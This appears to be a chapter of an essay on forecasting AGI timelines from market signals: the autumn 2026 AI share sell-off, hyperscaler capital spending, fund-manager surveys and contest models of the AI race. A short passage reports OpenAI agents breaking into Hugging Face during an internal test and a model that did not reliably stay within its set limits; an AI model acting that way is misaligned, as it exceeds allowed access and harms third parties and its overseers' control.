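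A crash in technology shares can be a poor guide to how soon a technology will spread. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, but internet use kept growing. According to the International Telecommunication Union, the number of users worldwide rose from about 400 million in 2000 to about 1 billion in 2005 and 2 billion in 2010. American online retail sales grew by more than half between 2000 and 2002, while the shares of online retailers were collapsing. A forecaster who reacted to the crash by delaying her predicted date for the billionth user by several years would have made her forecast worse.

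The American figures are more mixed. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of adults who used the internet rose from 14% in 1995 to 52% in 2000, but only to 68% in 2005. A forecaster who had extended the trend of the 1990s would have been too optimistic, and lengthening her forecast in 2000 would have helped. But the crash probably didn't cause the slowdown, since the people who most wanted to be online already were. She would have learned more by asking non-users whether they planned to go online.

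The crash was good evidence about other things, such as when telecoms companies would earn back their investment. Forecasters needed to separate when people would use the internet from when the companies building it would profit.

The comparison with AGI is imperfect because the internet already worked in 2000 and people only had to adopt it, whereas nobody has built AGI. A lack of money could therefore matter more for AGI than it did for the internet. The famous examples also all come from technologies that succeeded. Shares in makers of hydrogen fuel cells soared and collapsed around 2000 too, and fuel cells still power very few cars. If both successful and unsuccessful technologies go through crashes, a crash is weak evidence about whether AI will succeed.

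### The sell-off of autumn 2026

AI shares were at or near record prices at the start of October, and the Nasdaq Composite peaked on 6 October. In the month to 23 October, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip makers, fell 14%, and shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell more than 38%, according to The Business Times. The newspaper found no single piece of news behind the fall and suggested that investors had begun to question whether AI revenue could catch up with spending.

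Share prices fell further on 30 October after disappointing results from Alphabet and Amazon, according to Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Hits Third Correction of 2026 on Unwinding Tech Stock Bets* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Enters Correction as Megacap Results Amplify AI Fears* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, closed in correction on 2 November, meaning it had fallen at least 10% from a recent peak, though it was still up 11% for the year. Alphabet's shares had just had their worst day ever, after the company reported weaker revenue from search and advertising than investors expected. Bloomberg doesn't suggest it, but people switching from search engines to chatbots could also explain the weak revenue, in which case capable AI would have lowered the share price of a leading AI company.

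On 4 November the wider market had its best day after a midterm election in 44 years (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*), though data-centre shares were already falling. The next day, investors worried that newly elected Democratic governors would halt data-centre construction. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, its largest one-day drop since April 2025, and chip makers fell 12% (The Straits Times, 2026, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq*). UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028.

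A week later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports about his private life. The shares were down more than 7% in early trading (Manfredi, 2026, *Nvidia Stock Plunges Over 7% as CEO Jensen Huang Resigns*) and as much as 14.3% later in the day (Mint, *Nvidia stock plunges 14% to over one-year low as Jensen Huang quits*). This fall was almost as large as the one after DeepSeek's release, but it was unrelated to AI capabilities.

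Prices then partly recovered. The Nasdaq Composite ended November down 3.8%, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*. Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their initial offering price of $83, closed the month at $106.45. On 1 December Nvidia was still about 34% below its October record, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). That article lists the elections, Nvidia's leadership crisis and circular financing, in which AI companies fund their own customers, as the causes of November's fall. AI chip shares dropped sharply again on 4 December after weak employment figures, according to *Wall Street Schluss* (2026).

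AI models kept improving during these weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra five days after Huang resigned, and METR's November update showed continued gains.

### What fund managers doubted

Bank of America's monthly survey of professional fund managers measures their opinions more directly than prices do. In the November 2026 survey, a record net 38% said that companies were investing too much (the percentage who said too much minus the percentage who said too little), according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. The bank received replies from 169 managers, who together manage $461 billion, between 6 and 12 November, just after the worst day of the sell-off.

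The table also includes October figures from Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* and Kommersant's *Bank of America*, and figures for the previous November from Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment*.

| Answer | November 2025 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI bubble is the biggest risk | 45% | 23% | 34% |
| Companies should increase capital spending | 29% | – | 16% |
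| A hyperscaler will announce a spending cut within six months | – | 30% | 52% |
| Holding more technology shares than the index does (net) | – | 37% | 12% |

Fund managers reduced their technology holdings faster than in any month since June 2006, but they were less likely than a year earlier to name an AI bubble as the biggest risk. In November 2025, 53% of managers said that AI shares were already in a bubble. A forecaster who lengthened her timeline because of the 2025 survey would have done so just before the large gains of 2026 on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath. This is only one case, but it suggests that fund managers' worries about a bubble are weak evidence of what AI will soon be able to do.

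None of the reported questions was about what AI will be able to do or when. Globes interprets the answers as doubts about share prices and the scale of spending more than about the technology. Kommersant quotes the investment banker Ilya Sushkov, who says that investors now care less about the technology's potential than about whether the spending will produce profit and cash. Ted Parkhill, who runs an investment firm, told Reuters on the day of the largest fall that there was "no question" that AI would be transformative in the long run, but that not every AI share was priced correctly. People who own AI shares have a reason to sound confident, so such remarks aren't strong evidence. But the survey is consistent with them, since only 3% of managers expected a recession and most still wanted to hold shares.

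Doubts about profit and doubts about timing are hard to separate in the price itself. Suppose that investors expect a company to earn $100 million every year, starting six years from now, and that they discount future income at 10% a year. The company is worth about $621 million today. Each of the following changes would lower its value by about 17%:

- the profits start two years later
- the profits start on time but are 17% smaller
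- the discount rate rises to a little under 11.4%

Competition could reduce profits, and Federal Reserve policy could raise investors' discount rate. Even a two-year delay in profits needn't mean that AGI will be late, because customers could be slow to adopt AI or local governments could refuse to approve data centres. In the autumn of 2026 there was public evidence for all of these causes, but little that progress in AI itself had slowed.

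### Price moves that would be evidence about AGI

A price move is more informative when few other causes could explain it. Suppose a laboratory announces a system that can do most office work, and over the next few days its shares rise along with those of chip makers and power companies. Shares in firms that sell routine office work, such as payroll processing or call centres, fall sharply. Interest rates, export rules and company leadership haven't changed. General optimism would lift both groups of shares, so the opposite moves would suggest that investors expected AI to replace a great deal of human work soon. A rise in long-term real interest rates would strengthen this reading, but a fall like those around past releases would not refute it.

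Share prices would support a later AGI date if laboratories and chip makers fell together after a very large training run brought little improvement. Both groups have to fall, as DeepSeek's release shows, because investors may sell only chip makers' shares if they think progress has become cheaper, or only one laboratory's if they think a rival has overtaken it.

In both of these cases, however, the forecaster could look at the new system or the failed training run herself, and the price would add only other people's opinion of the same news. She could learn something new from prices if they moved before the news was public. Anthropic's shares might, for instance, rise for two weeks without explanation before the company announced an unexpectedly strong model. But unexplained moves of that length are common, so such a signal is easier to recognise afterwards than at the time.

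Option prices could help show when investors expect AGI. An option to buy a share at five times its current price within the next two or three years is almost worthless unless something extraordinary happens. If such options became much more expensive for many AI companies but not for other companies, investors would be giving more weight to an extreme boom in that period. However, they might be expecting a bubble rather than AGI. Options that run much longer are rare, so this method would not help with AGI in the 2040s.

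The sell-off of autumn 2026 meets none of these conditions. It was the Nasdaq 100's third correction in a year of record benchmark scores, and the first of the three came with the outbreak of war in Iran. A forecaster might generously give such a sell-off a 30% chance of happening that autumn if AGI will arrive by 2032, and a 35% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.86, which lowers a 25% forecast of AGI by 2032 to about 22%. Even this update looks too large, because most of the known causes of the sell-off were political, financial or personal, and so revealed little about investors' views of the technology.

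## What capital spending reveals about firms' beliefs

AI shares fell steeply in the autumn of 2026, but the companies that build most of the data centres barely changed their spending plans. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in late October, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend a combined $720–740 billion in 2026, about three times as much as in 2024.

A forecaster has some reason to trust capital spending more than share prices or interviews. An executive risks no money by predicting AGI, but a company could lose hundreds of billions of dollars by building data centres nobody needs. Executives also see evidence that outsiders don't, such as test results from unreleased models and orders from large customers. If outsiders can work out what a company must believe to spend so much, they learn something about that evidence. Economists call this approach revealed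 preference.

Sarma and colleagues treat the spending as an implicit forecast and compare it with spending during the AI boom of the 1980s. The most ambitious single project of that boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, cost about $500 million over a decade. By 2025, the large technology companies were spending more than 600 times that amount every year.

However, Sarma and colleagues warn that the companies that spend the most also tend to make the boldest claims about when AGI will arrive, so the spending doesn't independently confirm the claims. They add that companies may be spending because they fear their rivals, or because they have a lot of cash and few comparably attractive ways to invest it. They still rate capital investment "high" for robustness, meaning that the signal is consistent and independent, not that it predicts AGI accurately. That rating is hard to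 reconcile with their warning about independence. The spending does show that executives mean what they say about AI, since few would risk this much for publicity, but they could still be wrong.

### What productivity gain would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate how much more productive AI would have to become for the spending to break even. They use the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

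| Year | Capital expenditure ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 |
| 2023 | 150 |
| 2024 | 226 |
| 2025 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 |

None of the five had published a 2027 figure when the paper came out in June, so Wachter and Wachter estimated it from signed leases, customer contracts and recent growth.

In their model, the AI sector's output Y depends on its capital K, which is mainly chips and data centres, and on its productivity z:

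Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

They set α to 1/3, so each extra dollar of capital adds less output than the one before. Companies invest until the last dollar only just pays for itself:

α × (z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

The left side is what one more dollar of capital adds to yearly output. The right side is what that dollar costs per year, which is the return investors require, r, plus the share of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete, δ. Whatever the value of r, if r and δ stay the same, z/K must stay the same too. A company that wants three times as much capital must therefore think productivity has tripled.

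The remaining step is to find out how much the capital has grown. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of it wears out each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what had worn out. The companies then had $620 billion of capital. Suppose that productivity rises by a factor B. In the model, the companies expand their capital by that factor in the first year, while also making the usual replacements, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

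total spending = 620 × (0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × B)

Spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, which gives a B of about 2.7. With the paper's other values, the AI sector's output would have to rise from roughly $740 billion to $2 trillion a year.

The factor depends on uncertain inputs. If only 15% of the capital wears out each year, the factor falls to about 2.2. It is higher if the timing of the spending is taken into account. The model puts the whole expansion in 2024, but most of the money is being spent in 2026 and 2027, and newer equipment has had less time to wear out. Adding up the actual spending year by year gives a capital stock at the end of 2027 about 3.5 times its old size. The factor also varies between companies, from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

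### Where the growth scenarios come from

Wachter and Wachter then suppose that more booms of the same size may follow, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030. This gives three scenarios:

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP from AI by 2030 | AI share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
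| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% |

GDP grows much less than AI productivity because the AI sector starts at only about 3% of output.

Only the moderate scenario follows from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose a 50% probability of a boom because it represents the greatest uncertainty, and they justify it partly by citing the wide range of existing AGI forecasts. A forecaster who shortened her timeline because of the singularity scenario would mostly be updating on other people's timelines.

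For the years after 2030, they derive a 4% yearly chance of a boom from share prices. The low dividend yield of large American companies implies, on their assumptions, that dividends will grow by about 7% a year, and a 4% yearly chance of a 2.7-fold jump gives the same average growth. This step is weaker than the rest because it applies whole-market growth to the AI sector alone. Dividend yields are also low partly because many companies return cash through share buybacks.

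### How far the assumptions hold

The calculation estimates the boom that managers expect, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the managers could be wrong. As an example, they cite telecoms managers who took part in the bubble of the late 1990s. Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% of American GDP, compared with a forecast 2.4% for the five AI spenders in 2026. Wachter and Wachter also point out that the expected boom hasn't yet appeared in productivity statistics.

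Only some of the five companies have the private knowledge that the argument relies on. Alphabet and Meta train leading models themselves, but Amazon and Oracle build data centres largely for other companies' models. The 2027 estimate for Amazon relies partly on OpenAI's commitment to use about two gigawatts of computing capacity and on Anthropic's to secure up to five. Amazon's spending mainly shows that it expects these customers to pay. The optimism about AI comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders' forecasts are already public. A forecaster who counts both those forecasts and the data centres may therefore be counting the same opinion twice.

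Managers also don't bear most of the losses. Wachter and Wachter write that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with the spending, but this seems too strong for the largest ones. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion in cash from operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). If AI disappoints, their older businesses will probably keep them solvent, and shareholders will bear most of the cost. Shareholders already bear some of it, since Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in those nine months, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025.

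A chief executive may lose a bonus or a job for overbuilding or for missing the most important technology of the decade, and it isn't obvious which fear is stronger. Wachter and Wachter note that managers who dislike risk or change may invest too little, in which case the spending would understate their beliefs.

Lenders now have more reason to check the managers' judgement. In their latest quarters the five companies spent $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Some of the difference has to come from borrowing. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found in early November that the extra interest lenders demand from companies had risen noticeably, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Lenders are less optimistic than managers, but they also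 have less to gain if AI succeeds, because a loan pays the same interest however large the profits are.

The break-even condition may also be too strict, because the model assumes that a dollar of output always needs the same amount of capital. AI services may need more hardware per dollar of sales than the companies' older businesses. If they need twice as much, 2.7 times the capital would support only 1.35 times the sales, and the spending could break even with a much smaller boom. Over the first nine months of 2026, spending by the four largest companies rose 93% from a year earlier, while cash from operations rose only 24%. The companies may be building ahead of demand, or AI may be a more capital-intensive business.

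Rivalry could also lead companies to invest more in total than they could earn back. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, and the factors are still high. This shows that each company's spending needs a large boom to break even, but a company afraid of falling behind may accept a poor return.

### What the spending implies about AGI

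Even if every assumption holds, the spending doesn't need AGI to justify it. The boom that would justify it adds about $1.3 trillion a year to the AI sector's output. American employers alone pay their workers more than $15 trillion a year, so AI that could do most valuable work should eventually be worth far more than $1.3 trillion a year. Better coding tools, search, advertising and customer service might be enough to cover the cost of the data centres.

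Wachter and Wachter make a similar comparison with Dario Amodei's prediction of millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel laureates and work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. They treat this as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. That is more than 20 times the output they calculate for the AI sector after the first boom, and reaching it would take roughly three more booms of the same size.

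Executives explain the spending to shareholders mostly in terms of ordinary demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in either Amazon's or Alphabet's remarks. Executives may believe more than they tell shareholders, but they evidently think they can defend the budget without invoking AGI.

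The equipment firms buy also suggests a fairly short investment horizon. Microsoft now puts about 75% of its capital expenditure into short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). These chips last four to six years, so they have to pay for themselves by the early 2030s. But a manager who expected useful AI assistants in 2028 and AGI in 2045 could buy the same chips as one who expected AGI in 2030.

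A company that expected AGI very soon might want to spend much more but might not be able to. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. If chips and finished data centres are scarce, companies with very different timelines may spend similar amounts.

AI firms' capital spending is most useful as evidence against the view that AI is about to stall. Managers with access to unreleased models would be unlikely to order a trillion dollars' worth of equipment if those models had stopped improving. The spending is much less useful for deciding between AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2040.

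### Reconciling the spending with bond yields

Long-term real interest rates are well below what they should be if investors confidently expected AI to transform the economy within a decade. This conflicts little with the capital spending if the spending only requires the moderate scenario, which adds 0.8 percentage points a year to growth until 2030. Chow and colleagues found that real rates have risen by about half a point for each extra point of expected growth, so rates should rise by about 0.4 points in that scenario, which would be hard to notice among the other influences on them.

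Wachter and Wachter find that interest rates needn't rise much even in their more extreme scenarios. For moderately cautious investors, the safe real rate is 3.6% without AI and between 3.8% and 4.2% with it, because greater uncertainty about growth offsets much of the effect of faster growth. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises more, from about 0.4% to 1.0% in the singularity scenario. They add that safer government debt could lower Treasury yields further.

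These rates are for the period after 2030, when the yearly chance of a boom is 4%. The same formula raises the one-year rate by about 2.5 points if the chance is 50%, as the paper assumes for 2029. But this higher chance lasts only two years, so a ten-year yield would rise by less than one point.

Firms' capital spending on AI conflicts with bond investors' expectations only if the spending is a bet on AGI within a few years. Managers may be making that bet because they know something bond investors don't, or because they are too optimistic. The simplest explanation is that they aren't making it, since ordinary demand for AI could justify most of the spending.

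### Planned spending and surprises

Forecasters often cite the size of the spending, but they should react only to the part they didn't expect. If a company announced a budget in January and spends it by December, a forecaster who updated in January has nothing to add. Fitzgerald lists how the plans for 2026 changed during the year, in billions of dollars:

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
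| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The total rose by roughly 14% over the year, and almost all of that increase came before the sell-off.

Some of the increase in spending had nothing to do with beliefs about AI. Meta attributed one of its increases partly to higher component prices, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). A company that pays more for the same number of chips hasn't become more optimistic, so a forecaster should try to estimate how much computing power the money buys.

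Lower spending can be just as misleading. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, less than the $50.7 billion analysts had expected. 聯合新聞網 reports that suppliers had delivered some computing capacity late and that Microsoft hadn't changed its overall plans. The delay may slow Microsoft's work a little, but it isn't evidence of what the company thinks of AI.

For 2027, Amazon says it will spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Oracle plans to spend $90–95 billion in its 2027 financial year, up from about $55.7 billion. Analysts on average expect the four largest companies to spend $1.04 trillion in 2027, according to the Jefferies report that 金融界 describes. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for the same four companies was already $985 billion in June. Bank of America estimates as much as $1.16 trillion for the hyperscalers, according to LaC News24's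 *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). If the companies announce a record total of about $1 trillion early next year, a forecaster will learn almost nothing, because analysts already expect about that much.

A plan to spend $1.4 trillion at unchanged chip prices would be new information. Suppose such a plan has a 6% chance of appearing if AGI will arrive by 2032 and a 4% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a 25% forecast to 33%. The two chances are close because strong sales or fear of a rival could also lead a firm to make such a plan.

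Unexpected spending also reveals less about beliefs when the spender's views are well known. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its data centres in Tennessee, up from total planned investment of $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. In June, Wachter and Wachter had estimated only $60 billion for xAI in 2027. But in May, Musk had predicted that AI would exceed the sum of all human intelligence within five years. Forecasters already knew he held that view, and the plan shows that he is willing and able to act on it.

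New contracts reveal changes in companies' beliefs sooner than spending does, because companies have already signed the agreements that determine much of next year's spending. The five companies' commitments to future leases and purchases exceed $3 trillion, according to DonanımHaber's *Teknoloji devleri yapay zeka için 3 trilyon dolar daha harcayacak*, though some run for decades and not all are for data centres. Alphabet's purchase commitments grew from $332 billion at the end of March to $924 billion at the end of September. Part of this is for equipment that Alphabet will sell to other companies, but the increase is still a better sign of what its managers believed in the summer of 2026 than the $51.4 billion it spent in the third quarter.

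These contracts also make spending slow to react to bad news. A laboratory whose next model disappointed its managers might stop signing contracts months before its capital expenditure fell. Even an announced cut might not be a surprise, since about half of the fund managers in Bank of America's November survey already expected one. It would be more informative if several companies that train their own models cancelled orders at the same time, while chips were available and lenders were still willing to finance them.

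## Competition as a reason to invest and as evidence

A chief executive who doubts that AGI will come soon may still have good reason to spend heavily on data centres, because being late could cost the company more than building too much.

Take an illustrative case with invented figures. A company can spend $100 billion on computing power now. If AGI arrives and the company hasn't spent the money, rivals take its business and it loses $2 trillion. If AGI doesn't arrive, the company has wasted $100 billion. When p is the probability of AGI, the spending pays if

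p × $2 trillion > $100 billion

Spending is worthwhile at any probability above 5%. Managers who put the probability at 10% expect to avoid a loss of $200 billion, and those who put it at 60% expect to avoid one of $1.2 trillion, so both will spend. An outsider who sees data centres being built can rule out a belief below 5%, but can barely distinguish 10% from 60%, because the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1.

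The $2 trillion figure is realistic. Meta was worth nearly $1.8 trillion in October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Touts AI Progress While Escalating Its Bet On The Market*, and plans capital expenditure of about $140 billion this year. If that spending would save the whole company, it is worthwhile at any probability above 8%. If it would only halve the loss, the threshold is 16%. Meta also has to keep spending, and four such budgets cost $560 billion, which would require a probability of 31% even if they saved the whole company. Several years of heavy spending are therefore better evidence of belief than one year, unless ordinary AI products cover most of the cost.

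### What executives say about investing too little

In July 2024, an analyst on Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether the industry might soon have built too much. Pichai answered that for Alphabet "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", because the company could use surplus equipment elsewhere in its business. Being able to reuse equipment lowers the threshold further. If the company in the example could recover half of its $100 billion when AGI doesn't arrive, spending would pay at any probability above about 2.6%.

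The same analyst asked whether a shortage of training data would soon stop models from improving. Pichai said other improvements would keep capabilities rising either way. He was defending the budget without making any claim about AGI.

Alphabet's capital expenditure rose from $13 billion in that quarter to $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Pichai now describes the spending more cautiously, as "a long-range planning process, not a short-term allocation exercise", according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. A mistake would also be harder to absorb, because Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more in the quarter than its businesses generated and raised $41.1 billion by selling bonds and new shares. It still plans to increase capital expenditure significantly in 2027. Investors aren't clearly pressing Alphabet to spend more or less,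 because they fear both overspending and falling behind, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument on the Access podcast in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in planning for superintelligence in five years if it turned out to be possible in three. A company that reasons this way builds for an earlier date than it expects, so a forecaster who treated Meta's construction schedule as its median forecast would get too early a date.

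On 12 October 2026, Zuckerberg recalled that Meta had decided at the end of 2025 to commit $100–200 billion, before anyone had seen the models the money was for (Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*). Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said it was "not clear at all that it was going to work", according to NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work*. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that the finance chief had warned them that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

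Meta's managers doubted whether the company's own models would be good enough, which is a different question from whether AGI is near. They also told the story on the day Meta launched its new model, when a past risk is easy to present as brave. Still, they did spend on the scale of the invented example without being confident of the result. Nine days after the launch, Zuckerberg told investors that "our investments are paying off".

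One chapter of the podcast is titled "Why AI won't be winner-take-all". If several companies can profit from AGI, a company that gets there late doesn't lose everything, so justifying heavy spending takes a higher probability of AGI than it would if only one company could profit.

Other executives talk about the pressure from rivals. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* quotes Amodei as saying in December 2025 that competition creates "a lot of pressure to push things" and that every company, including his own, risks overextending itself. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said in September 2026 that he wasn't worried about OpenAI's plans for computing power, only about the world's.

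### The race as a game

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock published a simple model of contests that fits this situation. Each company's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. Let V be the value of the prize and p the probability that there is a prize to win. A company that spends x while its rivals spend y expects a profit of

pV × x ÷ (x + y) − x

and its best reply to its rivals is

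x = √(pV × y) − y

Suppose that there are two companies, V is $2 trillion and p is 10%, so that the expected prize is $200 billion. The best replies, in billions of dollars, are:

| Rival's spending | Best reply |
|---|---|
| 10 | 35 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 41 |
| 200 | 0 |

In this model, a company should respond to a rival's higher spending by spending more itself until the rival spends a quarter of the expected prize. Beyond that, it should cut back. The race escalates until each company spends $50 billion.

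If both companies spent $25 billion, their chances of winning would be the same, but each would expect a profit of $75 billion instead of $50 billion. Neither can safely cut alone, because if one company kept to $25 billion, the other could raise its expected profit to about $84 billion by spending $46 billion. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, described the same problem in a July 2026 statement, warning that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down by itself (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

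In the first example, the company could spend only $100 billion or nothing. Here, each of the two companies chooses how much to spend and settles on a quarter of pV, so the amount does depend on its beliefs. An outsider still can't work out p without knowing V, because a 10% chance of $6 trillion and a 60% chance of $1 trillion both lead to spending of $150 billion.

### What copying and restraint can show

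A company that raises its budget to match a rival's may have learned only what the rival is spending. In the table, when the rival raises its spending from $10 billion to $50 billion, the company's best reply rises from $35 billion to $50 billion, even though p hasn't changed. A forecaster should give the most weight to whichever company moved first, as with investors who copy one another.

An action that hurts a company commercially can be better evidence of what its managers believe, because managers without that belief would be less likely to take it. Stopping work during a race seems to be such an action. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that each choose how many safety precautions to take, knowing that precautions slow them down. Teams generally take fewer precautions when they have more rivals, and when they know more about each team's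 capabilities. A laboratory that stops training while its rivals are close behind does the opposite of what one would expect from this model.

OpenAI paused work on its models or delayed their release more than once in 2026. In July, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a late phase of training, for two weeks on models it meant to release. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests.

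Managers may have stopped because they sincerely believed the systems were becoming dangerous, but liability also explains their behaviour. Once a company's agents have broken into another firm, its lawyers will want the work stopped whether AGI is three years away or thirty. The shelving also makes commercial sense, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI lost little time, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

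The incidents are also better evidence than the pauses. A forecaster who has read how the agents got into Hugging Face already knows that they can carry out difficult attacks without help, and OpenAI's reaction adds only its managers' opinion. She might think the pauses had a 50% chance of happening if AGI will arrive by 2032 and a 45% chance if it won't, which would raise her probability of AGI by 2032 from 25% to 27%. The shelving of GPT-6.1 could even lower that probability for someone who thinks poor reliability is the main obstacle to AGI.

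### Calls for a slower pace

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The agreement was startling, but the later endorsements are weak evidence because a chief executive who stayed silent would have looked reckless.

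In the contest model, both companies gain $25 billion if they cut their spending together, even if neither has changed its mind about AGI or sees any danger in it. This is a reason to be suspicious when rivals in an expensive race favor a joint slowdown, because their motives may be purely financial. A slowdown can also give a laboratory that has fallen behind time to catch up, or help a leading one keep its position if new rules are too expensive for smaller competitors.

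A company that offers to slow down if everyone else does doesn't have to change anything until the others accept. Anthropic took on only one of the three steps by itself, admitting outside evaluators, according to ANI, and Altman promised to match it. Admitting evaluators needn't slow a company down. The companies also kept their data-centre budgets almost unchanged that autumn.

Some evidence suggests that the concern is sincere. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New* (2026) reports that AI companies were privately discussing a new safety body while their leaders made the public calls. Executives who wanted only good publicity would have had less reason to hold such talks, though a body of their own might also help them avoid stricter regulation. Anthropic went further in late November when it delayed its next model without waiting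 for its rivals. Its shares rose that day, however, so investors may not have seen the delay as much of a sacrifice.

The employees' statement from July is more useful to a forecaster than most of these actions because it includes a claim about timing, namely that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who can see unreleased work. But the signatories asked for the tools to slow down later, not for a pause, so they gave up little by signing. They also did not all agree about slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

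Competition also keeps better evidence private. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, but warn that a laboratory may not want to measure and publish it alone, partly because of competitive pressure. They suggest that the companies agree on common measurements. Forecasters would then have less need to guess what companies believe from their budgets and pauses.

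### How competition can change the date

Competition between companies can make AGI arrive sooner. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury modelled companies competing to make a discovery, where the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Each company decides at the start how much to invest, and investing more makes an early discovery more likely. When more companies compete, each invests less because it is less likely to win, but the discovery still comes sooner on average. Lee and Wilde (1980) assumed instead that companies pay for research only until one of them succeeds, and found that each company invests more when it has more rivals.

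Suppose a single company has a 10% chance of success each year, so that it would need about ten years on average. If four companies each tried less hard and had a 6% chance, the first success would take about four years on average. This example probably overstates the effect of competition in AI because it assumes that the companies' efforts are independent, while AI laboratories use similar methods and may repeat each other's work. They also compete for the same chips. When chips are scarce, some of the extra spending only raises chip prices, and dividing the chips among four laboratories leaves each with fewer for its largest training run.

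A slowdown by one company has a limited effect because the date of AGI depends on whoever gets there first. If the leading laboratory is two months ahead and stops for six, it delays AGI by about two months at most. If all the laboratories stop for six months, the delay could be close to six months, or less if they keep installing chips and improving their methods. An agreement among American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones, and Amodei gives competition with authoritarian countries as a reason to press ahead.

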